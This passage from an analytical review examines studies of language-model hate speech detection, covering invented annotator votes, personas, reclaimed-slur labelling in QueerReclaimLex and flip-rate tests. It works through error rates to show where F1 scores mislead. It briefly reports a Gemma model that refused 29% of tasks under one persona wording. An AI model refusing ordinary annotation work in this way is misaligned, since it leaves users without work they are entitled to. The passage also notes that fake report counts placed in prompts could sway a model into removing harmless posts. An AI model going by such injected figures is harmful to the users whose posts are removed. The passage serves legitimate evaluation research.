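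*Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization* (Hossain, Roy and Das, 2025) tested three small, older models on 1,000 comments from five regions, translated into English. The models had to say whether each comment was hate speech and guess its region. Despite its title, the study did not test geographical context as an input. Among the hateful comments each model caught, Code Llama named the right region for 37 of 353, DeepSeek Coder for 63 of 265 and Llama 2 for 37 of 94. The hate speech verdicts look unreliable because the published figures imply that Code Llama and DeepSeek Coder misjudged all 500 harmless comments while also missing many hateful ones, which suggests a fault in the scoring.

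### Inventing other people's votes

Masud and colleagues also deliberately leaked false labels to the models by telling them that a made-up percentage of annotators had called a post hateful or non-hateful. Without such a claim, FLAN-T5 labelled 56% of the posts hateful.

| Invented share of annotators | Labelled hateful when they supposedly said "hateful" | Labelled hateful when they supposedly said "non-hateful" |
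|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 45% | 77% |
| 25% | 67% | 56% |
| 50% | 72% | 57% |
| 75% | 79% | 44% |
| 100% | 81% | 11% |

FLAN-T5's labels changed with the percentages in the prompt, but not in a logically consistent way. If every annotator has to choose, saying that 25% call a post hateful is equivalent to saying that 75% call it non-hateful. Yet the model labelled 67% of posts hateful under the first wording and 44% under the second. Even the claim that three quarters of annotators had not found a post hateful could raise the rate above 56%, so the word "hateful" in the prompt seems to have had its own effect.

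Platforms have real numbers of this kind, such as how many users reported a post. If a prompt includes them, a group that organises false reports could push a model towards removing a harmless post. Masud and colleagues advise leaving such numbers out unless someone has checked their quality.

Telling GPT-3.5 who had already judged a post also changed its labels. It labelled 72% of German posts hateful when told that a native German speaker had found the post hateful, but only 37% when told that a non-native speaker had. Both judgements were invented, though the model may have reasonably given more weight to a native speaker's.

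### Background written by a model

Some posts are hard to judge because they refer to people or events that a classifier doesn't recognise. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write a short background note about each post, then gave both to a small classifier. They used 21,480 tweets and 10,995 multimodal memes (pictures with text). For the memes, the task was to find the misogynous ones.

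Of the four methods tested for combining a post with its background note, the best converted each into a separate list of numbers and joined the two lists, which kept the post distinct from the note. Having Gemini rewrite the post to include the background did worse, and on tweets it scored slightly lower than using the post alone.

| Method | Macro F1, tweets | Macro F1, memes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifier without background | 0.72 | 0.79 |
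| Classifier with background (best method) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini judging directly | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The notes improved macro F1 by 3 points for tweets and 6 for memes. For memes, some of the added information was probably visual, because Gemini saw the whole meme before writing its note, while the classifier without notes had only the meme's text and a one-sentence description of the picture. Gemini also did slightly better when it gave a verdict directly, so the notes may have helped largely by conveying Gemini's verdict to the classifier.

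Brook and Markov tried to prevent this. Their prompt asked Gemini for neutral background and didn't mention hate speech. But it also asked Gemini to identify implicit meaning and sarcasm, which can require much the same judgement as deciding whether a post is hateful. For a tweet calling for the killing of all Christians, Gemini's note added that many definitions count such calls as hate speech, which nearly states the label. Yet the classifier called this tweet hateful without the note and harmless with it. The researchers suggest that long, descriptive notes can make obvious hate less prominent.

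The tweet results are better evidence that the notes carried information, because the classifier with notes beat both Gemini and the classifier alone. But combining two imperfect models can improve results even if neither supplies new facts. Results from a classifier that used only the notes would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but Brook and Markov didn't report any.

Adding background can also cause errors. One tweet warned people that becoming a "groyper", a member of an American far-right movement, ruins lives. The classifier flagged the warning as hate after Gemini added an explanation of what groypers believe. Across roughly 4,300 test tweets, adding background caused 187 new false alarms and 158 new misses, but it fixed more errors than it caused.

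Gemini received only the post, so its notes could include what a slur means and the fact that some people reclaim it, but not whether the post's author belonged to the group the slur targets.

### Giving the judge a persona

Other researchers assigned the model an identity, with prompts such as "You are a Muslim and a data annotator". These prompts describe the annotator rather than the speaker. If the model's judgements change, they may reflect how Muslims see such posts, or the model may just have become stricter about everything. To show that it can account for who is speaking, the model would have to accept a phrase from one speaker and flag the same phrase from another while its assigned role stayed the same.

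A model's assigned persona is easy to confuse with the speaker's identity when the post contains a slur. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, cite earlier work in which a Black persona led a model to raise the possibility that the n-word might be reclaimed. That was sensible, but the model still had no information about the speaker's race and could have interpreted a white speaker's use of the word in the same way.

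Gajewska and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini judge 1,200 ToxiGen texts about six groups, using personas from inside or outside the group each text was about. For texts about Muslims, for example, the persona was a Muslim or a Catholic. With simple personas, the one from inside the group was more accurate in every case. However, the reference labels came from general crowdworkers, so the result shows only that a Muslim persona agreed with crowdworkers more than a Catholic one did. It does not show whether the Muslim persona agreed with Muslims.

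The team also built detailed personas from Wikipedia searches on the topics of each post, which could leak opinions on those topics into the prompt. For a post arguing that only people born in the United States should live there, the system produced a devout Catholic woman who was wary of "unchecked immigration". The model's verdict could then follow from her view of immigration, regardless of her religion.

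Masud and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 labelled 46% of posts hateful when given the persona of a man, 54% when given that of a woman and 58% when given that of a non-binary person. They scored the personas' labels against the majority label, so the results don't show whether these differences match those between real men, women and non-binary people.

Studies that compared personas with people found poor or partial matches. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, used the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types based on four traits. In a survey of 293 people who each judged 20 texts, "feeling" types tended to call more texts hate speech. In four small models, the "thinking" personas leaned towards calling texts hateful. Under two personas that differed in only one trait, the model Qwen2.5-7B gave different judgements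 on 63% of texts in one dataset.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2025), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested whether such changes were only reactions to wording. They gave seven models 162 personas, along with 30 control personas worded as variants of "helpful assistant". The 162 personas changed toxicity ratings more than the controls did, so the identities had some effect. In most of the models, the links between a persona's attitudes and its ratings also resembled those in people. But human annotators with more racist beliefs rated tweets attacking Black people as less offensive and tweets in African American English as more offensive, and most models' personas did not reproduce this pattern. Wording also had an effect, as one Gemma model refused to answer 29% of the time across all tasks as a "black person" but only 3% as an "african-american person".

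The group differences that a model given a persona has to reproduce can be small. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) lists offensiveness ratings for 1,500 comments on a five-point scale. The average rating was 1.87 among white annotators and 2.10 among Black annotators. The averages for men and women were almost identical, at 1.88 and 1.89.

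Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, made the most direct comparison. They tested 23 models on texts that people of known gender, age, race and education had rated, including 1,500 Reddit comments rated for offensiveness. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the actual spread of ratings in a group:

s = 1 − EMD / 4

The Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's probabilities would have to move to match the people's ratings. The score s ranges from 0 for the worst possible mismatch to 1 for a perfect match. The effect of a persona is s with the persona minus s without it, both measured against the same group.

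One comment in the data tells conservative politicians to stop controlling women's bodies. Four men gave it low to middling ratings for offensiveness. Of four women, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. The average was the same for both groups. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered as a man, it spread its probability over the lower and middle ratings and scored 0.91. When it answered as a woman, it gave 84% to "not offensive at all" and scored 0.67. The second answer missed the disagreement among the four women and may reflect a stereotype of how women would react to this topic.

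Without a persona, the models matched white, college-educated annotators best. In models trained to follow instructions, personas moved judgements closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. Combining two attributes made this worse. Because the effects were opposite, personas seemed to make little difference when results were averaged over all groups. A moderator who asks such a model to answer as a member of a minority group may therefore get a judgement further from that group's own than if the prompt had named no identity.

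## Reclaimed slurs judged with and without the speaker's identity, 2024

In 2024, Dorn and colleagues built QueerReclaimLex, a dataset of short posts containing slurs for LGBTQ people. Transgender and non-binary annotators labelled every post twice, once as if an ingroup member had written it and once as if an outgroup member had.

The researchers concluded that language models wrongly flag many ingroup posts, and their published numbers support this. They also concluded that stating the speaker's identity helps only a little, which is true of some models and prompts but not others. Their third conclusion, that models do worst when a post itself shows that its author is ingroup, comes mostly from using F1 when harmful posts are rare.

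### From tweets to test posts

The posts began as tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles, drawn from a collection of 3 million tweets by about 3,000 users. The team looked for tweets that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, scored as highly toxic even though they used a slur in a possibly harmless way. They replaced each slur with a blank, which gave 109 templates such as "intergenerational [SLUR] friendships are soooo important".

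They then filled the blanks in the 109 templates with each of eight slurs, which made 872 posts. Five of the slurs refer to people whose gender falls outside social norms. The other three are "queer", one slur for gay men and one for lesbians.

Six annotators recruited through the organisation Queer in AI judged the posts, with two assigned to each post. Four of them answered a survey about themselves. All four were between 25 and 34 years old and identified with the word "queer". Two identified with the slur for lesbians, two with the one for gay men, and only one with any of the slurs for transgender people that the survey covered. Some annotators were therefore probably judging words that had never applied to them.

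Annotators could label a post harmful (1), not harmful (0) or uncertain (0.5) for each supposed speaker. The definition of harm had eleven criteria. Nine, including using a slur pejoratively and attacking, silencing or stereotyping a minority, applied only to outgroup speakers. The other two, causing another person reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system such as sexism, applied to any speaker.

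This definition guarantees some of the difference between the two labels. On a literal reading, a gay man who uses a slur to insult another gay man meets none of the nine outgroup criteria, and his post is harmful only if it is frightening or defends oppression. The experiment can show whether models follow a rule that treats ingroup and outgroup speakers differently, but not whether the rule is right.

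### How much the speaker changed the human labels

The annotators labelled 15.5% of posts harmful when they assumed the speaker was in the ingroup, and 82.4% when they assumed an outgroup speaker. If the two shares describe the same posts, at least two thirds of the posts were labelled harmful only for an outgroup speaker. A model that isn't told who is speaking has to give each post the same label in both cases, so it could match at most about two thirds of the annotators' labels.

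Two linguistically trained annotators also sorted the posts by how they used the slur. Ingroup posts were more likely to count as harmful when they were sarcastic or used the slur to label somebody else or a whole group. No ingroup post that recalled someone else's use of a slur counted as harmful. Outgroup posts were less likely to count as harmful when they quoted or discussed the slur, recalled its use, objected to it or talked about identity. The annotators seem to have judged more sensibly than if they had followed their definition exactly, since they counted some ingroup posts that slurred other people as harmful. A model that did follow the definition exactly would have labelled some of those posts harmless and been marked wrong.

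Annotators agreed more often on posts by ingroup speakers (83%) than on posts by outgroup speakers (69.5%). Dorn and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa values of 0.80 and 0.60, which are too high for the ordinary version of kappa. If two people use three labels in similar proportions, 83% agreement gives a kappa of at most about 0.75, and 69.5% gives at most 0.54. The researchers may have used a weighted version, which gives partial credit when one person answers "uncertain". The percentages are easier to interpret, and they show that annotators often disagreed about what an outsider may say.

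### Five systems and three prompts

Two of the five systems, Detoxify and Perspective, were text-only classifiers. The other three were language models that are now several generations old: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA 2 (13 billion parameters), and Mistral (7 billion parameters). The language models returned a harm score between 0 and 1 under each of three prompts.

The first prompt, "vanilla", defined harm, explained the terms "ingroup" and "outgroup", and presented the post. It stated that the speaker's group matters but did not identify that group. The second, "identity", added an explicit marker such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." The third, "identity-cot" (for chain of thought, or reasoning written out in steps), also gave four worked examples, each with a marker, a post, a score and an explanation. In one example, a transgender author describes a customer who didn't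 want to pay for coffee because of who was serving it. The post is scored 0, with the explanation that recounting such an experience is not harmful.

The second prompt differs from the first only in the marker, so comparing them isolates the effect of naming the speaker. The third prompt also adds worked examples, which show the model how these researchers apply their definition and might help even without a marker. A fourth prompt with worked examples but no marker would have separated the two effects.

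The table gives precision, recall and F1 in that order. The last column covers 464 posts whose wording both annotators thought implied an ingroup speaker, scored against the ingroup labels. The bottom row gives calculated scores for a hypothetical system that flags every post.

| System and prompt | Ingroup speaker (752 posts) | Outgroup speaker (641 posts) | Ingroup speaker implied (464 posts) |
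|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 0.15 / 0.66 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.47 / 0.59 | 0.04 / 0.60 / 0.08 |
| Perspective | 0.23 / 0.55 / 0.33 | 0.80 / 0.28 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.47 / 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5, no identity | 0.18 / 0.97 / 0.31 | 0.84 / 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.05 / 0.93 / 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5, identity | 0.24 / 0.92 / 0.39 | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.07 / 0.80 / 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5, identity and examples | 0.31 / 0.90 / 0.47 | 0.87 / 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.10 / 0.73 / 0.23 |
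| LLaMA 2, no identity | 0.19 / 0.90 / 0.31 | 0.82 / 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.06 / 0.87 / 0.11 |
| LLaMA 2, identity | 0.18 / 0.92 / 0.30 | 0.79 / 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.06 / 0.87 / 0.11 |
| LLaMA 2, identity and examples | 0.40 / 0.78 / 0.53 | 0.81 / 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.14 / 0.73 / 0.23 |
| Mistral, no identity | 0.24 / 0.65 / 0.36 | 0.81 / 0.32 / 0.46 | 0.08 / 0.73 / 0.15 |
| Mistral, identity | 0.31 / 0.42 / 0.36 | 0.80 / 0.20 / 0.32 | 0.11 / 0.40 / 0.17 |
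| Mistral, identity and examples | 0.32 / 0.28 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.49 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.33 / 0.24 |
| *Flags everything (calculated)* | 0.16 / 1.00 / 0.27 | 0.82 / 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.03 / 1.00 / 0.06 |

The paper's text disagrees with these tables in a few places. Most seriously, Dorn and colleagues write in the conclusion that F1 fell by 19.8% on average when they told the models that a post's author was an ingroup member. In the table, adding that marker raised GPT-3.5's F1 from 0.31 to 0.39, lowered LLaMA 2's by 0.01 and left Mistral's unchanged. The text also gives LLaMA 2 an F1 of 0.82 for outgroup posts with the identity prompt, but the table gives 0.80. GPT-3.5's F1 for the 464 posts also looks wrong. The table lists it as 0.23, but a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 0.73 give about 0.18.

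### Why the F1 scores mislead

Scores are higher on outgroup posts than on ingroup posts, often by a wide margin, in every row of the table except Mistral with the identity prompt. With no identity in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on outgroup posts and 0.31 on ingroup posts. Most of that difference would appear even if a system flagged every post. Such a system would score 0.90 on the outgroup posts, because most of them are harmful, and 0.27 on the ingroup posts, because few are.

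The calculation is short. A system that flags everything has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the base rate b, so:

F1 = 2b / (1 + b)

With b at 0.155 this is 0.27, and with b at 0.824 it is 0.90.

The outgroup results look poor against this baseline, since the best F1 was 0.81 and flagging everything scores 0.90. In the ingroup column, most of the scores with no identity in the prompt are only slightly above the baseline of 0.27, and Detoxify's is below it. LLaMA 2 with worked examples improved on the baseline most clearly, scoring 0.53.

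Deleting every outgroup post that contains a slur would also delete people's objections to slurs and their accounts of hearing them, so none of this means that a platform should flag everything. A system can get a high F1 without being able to tell those posts from abuse, at least when abuse makes up most of the test.

The same problem affects comparisons between datasets. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected real examples of queer slang and tested Detoxify on 790 of them, half harmful and half harmless. It scored an F1 of 0.65. They compared this with its scores of 0.25 and 0.59 on QueerReclaimLex and took the difference to confirm that classifiers are more likely to misjudge reclaimed slurs. But if half the ingroup posts in QueerReclaimLex had been harmful, the same error rates would have given Detoxify an F1 of about 0.56 instead of 0.25, so most of the gap between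 0.25 and 0.65 comes from the different proportions of harmful posts.

Their conclusion may still be right, because Detoxify wrongly flagged only about 13% of the harmless slang examples, compared with roughly 69% of the harmless ingroup posts (both calculated). Even that comparison is biased against Detoxify, though, because Dorn and colleagues chose their tweets partly for their high Detoxify toxicity scores, which made a high rate of false alarms almost certain.

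### False positive rates

For someone whose harmless post might disappear, the false positive rate is more informative than F1. Dorn and colleagues do not report it, but it follows approximately from the other figures:

false positive rate = recall × (1 / precision − 1) × b / (1 − b)

LLaMA 2 wrongly flagged an estimated 71% of harmless ingroup posts when the prompt gave no identity, and 22% when it gave the speaker's identity and worked examples. The estimate assumes that 15.5% of the 752 posts were harmful, or about 117, which leaves about 635 harmless ones. With no identity in the prompt, the model flagged 90% of the harmful posts, or about 105. Those made up 19% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 554 posts, of which about 449 were harmless. The same calculation gives about 137 false alarms with the identity and worked examples.

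| Harmless posts flagged (calculated) | Ingroup speaker | Outgroup speaker | Ingroup speaker implied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detoxify | 69% | 62% | 48% |
| Perspective | 34% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5, no identity | 81% | 57% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5, identity | 54% | 77% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5, identity and examples | 37% | 37% | 22% |
| LLaMA 2, no identity | 71% | 55% | 45% |
| LLaMA 2, identity | 77% | 99% | 45% |
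| LLaMA 2, identity and examples | 22% | 89% | 15% |
| Mistral, no identity | 38% | 35% | 28% |
| Mistral, identity | 17% | 23% | 11% |
| Mistral, identity and examples | 11% | 57% | 5% |

LLaMA 2 improved much more on ingroup posts than its F1 suggests. F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.53, which still looks poor, but the share of harmless posts the model flagged fell from about 70% to 22%, while recall fell only from 90% to 78%. That is a large gain from a change of prompt, though 22% would still be far too high for a platform that removed posts automatically.

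The marker by itself had mixed effects. It cut GPT-3.5's false positive rate on ingroup posts from 81% to 54%, and the model still caught 92% of the harmful ones. LLaMA 2 flagged slightly more harmless ingroup posts with the marker, and improved only with the worked examples. Mistral mostly became more lenient towards ingroup speakers, regardless of what they wrote. It flagged fewer harmless posts as its prompt grew, but the share of harmful posts it caught also fell, from 65% to 28%.

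For outgroup speakers, the models seem to have been almost unable to identify the harmless posts. With the identity prompt, LLaMA 2 flagged 80% of the harmful posts and nearly all of the harmless ones. Most of the published precision values are close to or below 0.82, which is about what flagging posts at random would give. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with worked examples, flagging 53% of harmful posts and 37% of harmless ones. The other models may have learned little more than that outgroup speakers shouldn't use slurs, a rule that fails whenever an outgroup speaker quotes a slur to object to it.

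### The assumptions behind the false positive rates

Rounding alone can change the calculated rates by several points, especially where precision is very low. The outgroup figures are also uncertain because they are based on only about 113 harmless posts.

A bigger uncertainty is what happened to the posts that annotators marked as uncertain. Of the 872 posts, Dorn and colleagues removed 88 on which one annotator answered "harmful" and the other "not harmful". That leaves 784, but they scored the systems on 752 posts for ingroup speakers and 641 for outgroup speakers. The other missing posts presumably had uncertain labels, which were more common for outgroup speakers. The calculations depend on this, and on the shares of 15.5% and 82.4% referring to the posts that remained. The researchers also don't state the score at which they counted a post as flagged.

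The results from the first prompt provide a check on the assumptions. That prompt doesn't identify the speaker, so each post gets a single verdict, which the researchers compared with both labels. The two columns have at least 521 posts in common, so the shares of posts flagged should be similar. But the calculation implies that LLaMA 2 flagged 74% of the posts in the ingroup column and 54% of those in the outgroup column, and the other four systems show gaps in the same direction. The posts left out of one column could explain these gaps only if they were very unusual.

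The gaps would mostly disappear if about 12% of the scored ingroup posts were harmful, rather than 15.5%. LLaMA 2's false positive rate would then have fallen from about 52% to 16%. Worked examples and a stated identity removed roughly 70% of LLaMA 2's false positives on ingroup posts whatever the true share of harmful posts, because the base rate cancels out when one rate is divided by the other.

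The outgroup result is less certain. If only 75% of the scored outgroup posts had been harmful, a precision of 0.80 would be slightly better than chance, and the models would have shown some ability to recognise harmless uses by outsiders.

### Posts that reveal an ingroup speaker

Some posts show who is speaking without any marker. In one template, the author writes that not all members of the group write code and that "some of us are actually really dumb", where "us" places the author in the group. Dorn and colleagues tested the systems on the 464 posts with such cues, and none scored an F1 above 0.24. They concluded that language models fail to use evidence of ingroup membership in the text.

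The simpler cause of the low scores is that hardly any of these posts were harmful. The paper doesn't give the number, but it was probably 15, because the recalls (0.33, 0.40, 0.47, 0.60, 0.73, 0.80, 0.87 and 0.93) are all fifteenths rounded to two places. The recalls would also fit 30 harmful posts, but GPT-3.5's precision of 0.05 would then mean that it had flagged more than 500 posts, and there were only 464.

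With 15 harmful posts and 449 harmless ones, even a few false alarms sharply lower precision. Mistral with worked examples had the best F1, at 0.24. It caught 5 harmful posts and wrongly flagged about 21 harmless ones, a false positive rate of roughly 5%.

In the calculated table, every system has a lower false positive rate on posts whose text reveals an ingroup speaker than on ingroup posts in general. With the 12% base rate, the differences shrink and for some models nearly vanish, but none clearly reverses. So there is no reason in the published numbers to think that models did worse when the text revealed an ingroup speaker. The models may have used some of the cues, or the posts may just have sounded friendlier.

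The models are still not good at this task. With no identity in the prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged more than half of the harmless posts in which the author was clearly talking about their own group, and LLaMA 2 flagged nearly half.

A misreading of F1 also appeared in *Flagged for Being Queer*, a news article from the researchers' university, which reported that models were in some cases "right less than 24% of the time" (Cohen, 2024). F1 is not the share of correct answers. Mistral, which had an F1 of 0.24, judged about 93% of the 464 posts correctly. That accuracy isn't impressive, since a model that judged every post harmless would have been right about 97% of the time without catching any harm.

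### How much the slur alone explained

A model that ignores context might simply treat some slurs as worse than others. To measure this, Dorn and colleagues fitted a linear regression that tried to predict a model's harm score from nothing but the slur in the post:

score = β₀ + β₁ × (slur 1) + … + β₇ × (slur 7) + error

Each bracket is 1 if the post contains that slur and 0 otherwise. The eighth slur has no term because the other seven are compared with it. The useful result is R², the share of the variation in scores that the choice of slur explains. The team put every slur into every template, so a slur can't score higher just because it appeared in nastier sentences, apart from small imbalances caused by the removed posts.

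The particular slur explained more of the variation in the language models' scores than in the human labels. R² was at least 0.19 for all three models when the prompt didn't give the speaker's identity, compared with at most 0.05 for the human labels. All three models gave their highest average scores to the same three slurs, one for gay men and two for transgender people. R² fell as the prompts added the speaker's identity and worked examples.

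This is good evidence that the models relied less on the slur when they had more information, and weaker evidence that their judgements improved. R² falls when the slur has a smaller effect, but also when scores vary more for any other reason. A model that produced random scores would have an R² near zero. Mistral's F1 on ingroup posts didn't improve with the longer prompts.

R² can also be small when there is a real difference between slurs. With eight equally common slurs, R² could be 0.05 even if people called one of them harmful about 25 percentage points less often than the other seven. "Queer", which outsiders now use widely, could be such a word. The regression therefore doesn't settle whether the speaker's identity should count for less with some slurs than with others.

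### Few annotators, swapped slurs and old models

The 872 posts come from only 109 sentences, each repeated with eight slurs, so a model that misreads one sentence may make the same mistake eight times. The 15 harmful posts among the 464 could have come from just two sentences, in which case the recalls in that column would be very weak evidence of how well the models detect harmful posts in general.

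Each label comes from only two of the six annotators. They gave both the ingroup and outgroup labels for the same posts, which made the purpose of the comparison obvious and may have led them to exaggerate the contrast. Separate groups of annotators, each told about only one speaker, would have avoided this. Dorn and colleagues say they want to repeat the work with more annotators from the queer community.

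Even the column of posts that imply an ingroup speaker depends on a difficult judgement. Veloso and colleagues asked 33 volunteers, most of them familiar with queer slang, whether an author belonged to the group a term refers to. Their agreement with the study's main annotator was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on whether the text was harmful was higher, at 0.66. The QueerReclaimLex team required both annotators to agree, which removes some doubtful cases but can't show that the real author belonged to the group.

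Swapping slurs separates the effect of the word from that of the sentence, but it also changes who the ingroup is. For example, a joke by a non-binary person about "queer" coworkers becomes a joke about transgender women or lesbians, and the original author may not belong to either group. Swapping also produces some posts that nobody would write. "History will say they hated him for his [SLUR] swag" makes little sense with a slur for lesbians. An annotator may hesitate over such a post because it is odd, and a model may never have seen anything like it. Later researchers studied the speaker's identity with other methods, including conjoint experiments in 2025 and a multilingual test on authors' biographies in 2026.

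The most obvious limit is the models tested, because their error rates can't be assumed to hold for current systems. Once Jigsaw closes Perspective, that part of the experiment will also be impossible to repeat.

A later audit suggests that the difficulty didn't end with GPT-3.5. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested general models (including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) and several moderation systems on 300 posts containing the n-word, a slur for gay men or a slur for women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming its author was also a member, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed.

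The models classified slurs as reclaimed or derogatory under two prompts. The first contained only that question, while the second also defined both terms and included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets. With the second prompt, F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3.1 and for WildChat, an older model.

A system that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation beat that figure, and only with the second prompt. That system would also score an F1 of about 0.74 (calculated). The F1 of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when the researchers added to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, but stayed below that baseline. The change lowered the model's average estimated probability that a post broke the rules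 by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang interpret this as the model becoming more lenient rather than better at telling the two kinds of post apart, but the larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests a little of both.

The audit can't show how much the speaker's identity contributed, because the second prompt for the general models added definitions, a new role for the model and an ingroup author together, and no prompt described an outgroup author. Dorn and colleagues tested three much older models, but their design gives a more direct answer. It includes both ingroup and outgroup speakers, and one pair of prompts differs only in the marker.

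## Counting how often verdicts flip when a speaker is named or a dialect is added, 2024 to 2025

Dorn and colleagues could check whether a speaker marker improved a model's verdicts because they had human labels for both ingroup and outgroup speakers. Such labels are slow to collect. A faster method is to have a model judge many texts with and without a marker and count how often its verdict changes. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,000 sentences.

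These studies treat a changed verdict as a sign of brittleness. That is reasonable only if who is speaking doesn't affect whether a sentence is hateful, and with reclaimed slurs it often does.

### How the flip test works

Malik's team used two kinds of marker for each of five speaker identities. The explicit marker put "The [identity] person said" in front of the sentence. For the implicit marker, the small language model Llama-3-8B rewrote the sentence in a dialect associated with the identity. The measure is the flip rate:

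flip rate = (sentences whose marked and unmarked versions get different verdicts) / (all sentences)

In the first version of the study, which Malik and colleagues presented at a workshop in December 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo changed its verdict on about 2% of the explicitly marked sentences and 8% to 11% of the dialect versions. Llama-3-8B changed its verdict on 24% of sentences when the marker identified the speaker as African-American. Each rate is based on 3,000 sentences, so sampling error could shift it by only a point or two.

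The final version appeared in November 2025 and covers three large language models and one smaller language model. Its main conclusions are that dialect causes more flips than naming the speaker, that the rate varies between identities, and that larger models are more robust. Its title now refers to the speaker's "linguistic identity" instead of "ethnicity", which is more accurate because a dialect such as African American English (AAE) is only a rough guide to ethnicity. GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-8B were superseded long ago, so their flip rates are only of historical interest.

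### From flips to errors

Suppose that the correct label for a sentence is the same whoever says it. Each flip then turns a right verdict into a wrong one, or a wrong one into a right one. Let A be a model's accuracy on unmarked sentences, f its flip rate, and w the share of all sentences that it first misjudged and then flipped. Its accuracy on marked sentences is:

A′ = A − f + 2w

If a model is 99% accurate on unmarked text and flips 10% of its verdicts when the text is marked, its accuracy must fall to between 89% and 91%. Only 1% of its original verdicts were wrong, so w, the share of verdicts that flip from wrong to right, is at most 1%. On 3,000 sentences, errors would rise from 30 to between 270 and 330. This serious loss would fall entirely on users who write in the dialect.

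A flip rate of 2% is much less worrying, because the same model would still be right at least 97% of the time. For weak models, the flip rate alone is a very poor guide to accuracy. A model that starts at 70% accuracy and flips on 24% of sentences could end up anywhere between 46% and 94%.

The flip rate also doesn't show which way the verdicts changed. Two models can each flip on 10% of texts, one because it starts flagging harmless texts and the other because it stops flagging hateful ones. Counting the flips in each direction helps, but the counts depend on the mix of texts. If 90% of a test set is hateful, an accurate model gives few "harmless" verdicts that could flip. A better measure is the change in the share of texts flagged, reported separately for harmless and hateful texts.

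The Jaccard overlap measures how far different identities flip the verdicts on the same sentences. It divides the number of sentences that flip under both of two markers by the number that flip under at least one. If each marker flipped 10% of sentences at random, the overlap would be about 0.05. An overlap close to 1 would mean that the same sentences flip whoever is speaking, which would suggest that they are borderline cases that almost any edit would flip. A low overlap would suggest that particular identities affect particular sentences, or that the flips are mostly noise.

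### When a verdict should change

These tests all assume that the correct label stays the same when a speaker is named or a dialect is added. In QueerReclaimLex, the labels of at least two thirds of the posts depended on the speaker, so a model that matched the annotators perfectly would look extremely brittle on a flip test.

An invented example shows how badly the flip test can conflict with accuracy. Three models judge 3,000 unmarked posts perfectly. Adding a speaker marker changes the correct label of 300 posts, all containing reclaimed slurs. The first model never flips, so it gets those 300 wrong. The second flips on only those 300 and makes no errors. The third flips on 300 other posts, so it makes 600 errors. The second and third models both have a flip rate of 10%, and the flip test ranks the first model above them.

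A verdict should change with the speaker's identity only if that identity gives an informed reader a reason to see the text differently. Learning that the speaker is Jamaican gives no such reason when a sentence calls for violence against Muslims, makes a threat, or claims that some group is subhuman, so the verdict should stay the same. A model that changes its verdict on sentences like these is applying different standards to different speakers, and Malik and colleagues are right to count that as a fault.

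Reclaimed slurs are the clearest case for the other standard. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, point to pairs of cases in HateCheck that share a word but need opposite labels. In one case, the speaker tells someone that they are nothing more than the n-word. In another, the speaker calls his friends the same word and says they are the "closest thing to family" he has. But the sentences differ in more than the speaker, so a model could label both correctly from the affection in the second.

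Sabadin and colleagues also construct a pair of cases in which a 13-year-old receives the same message, "don't tell your mum about our chats". In one case an unknown adult sends it, and in the other the child's older sibling sends it about a surprise present. The first is a known grooming tactic and the second is harmless, so a model that gave both the same verdict would be stable but wrong about one of them. The example doesn't involve slurs or ethnicity. The useful information is the sender's relationship to the child, which an ethnic label can't supply.

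Dialect needs slightly different treatment because it can be evidence of who is speaking. If a post uses a slur that Black people have reclaimed, AAE grammar makes it more likely that the speaker is Black, so a model could reasonably pass a post that it would flag in Standard English. Flips from hateful to harmless therefore have to be checked one by one. Flips from harmless to hateful are nearly always faults, because putting a harmless sentence into AAE doesn't make it hateful if the meaning stays the same.

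A fair test would include both texts whose labels should change when the speaker or dialect is specified and texts whose labels should not. It would report how often the model fails to flip its verdict on the first group and how often it flips on the second. Reporting only one of these error rates would be misleading, because a model could avoid errors on the first group by reacting to every identity or dialect marker, and on the second by ignoring them all.

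### Other reasons a verdict might flip

Even where labels should stay fixed, a flip may not be caused by the speaker's identity, because some models give different answers when they judge the same text twice. Running the unmarked sentences a second time would show how often verdicts flip without a marker, and only flips above that rate can be attributed to the marker.

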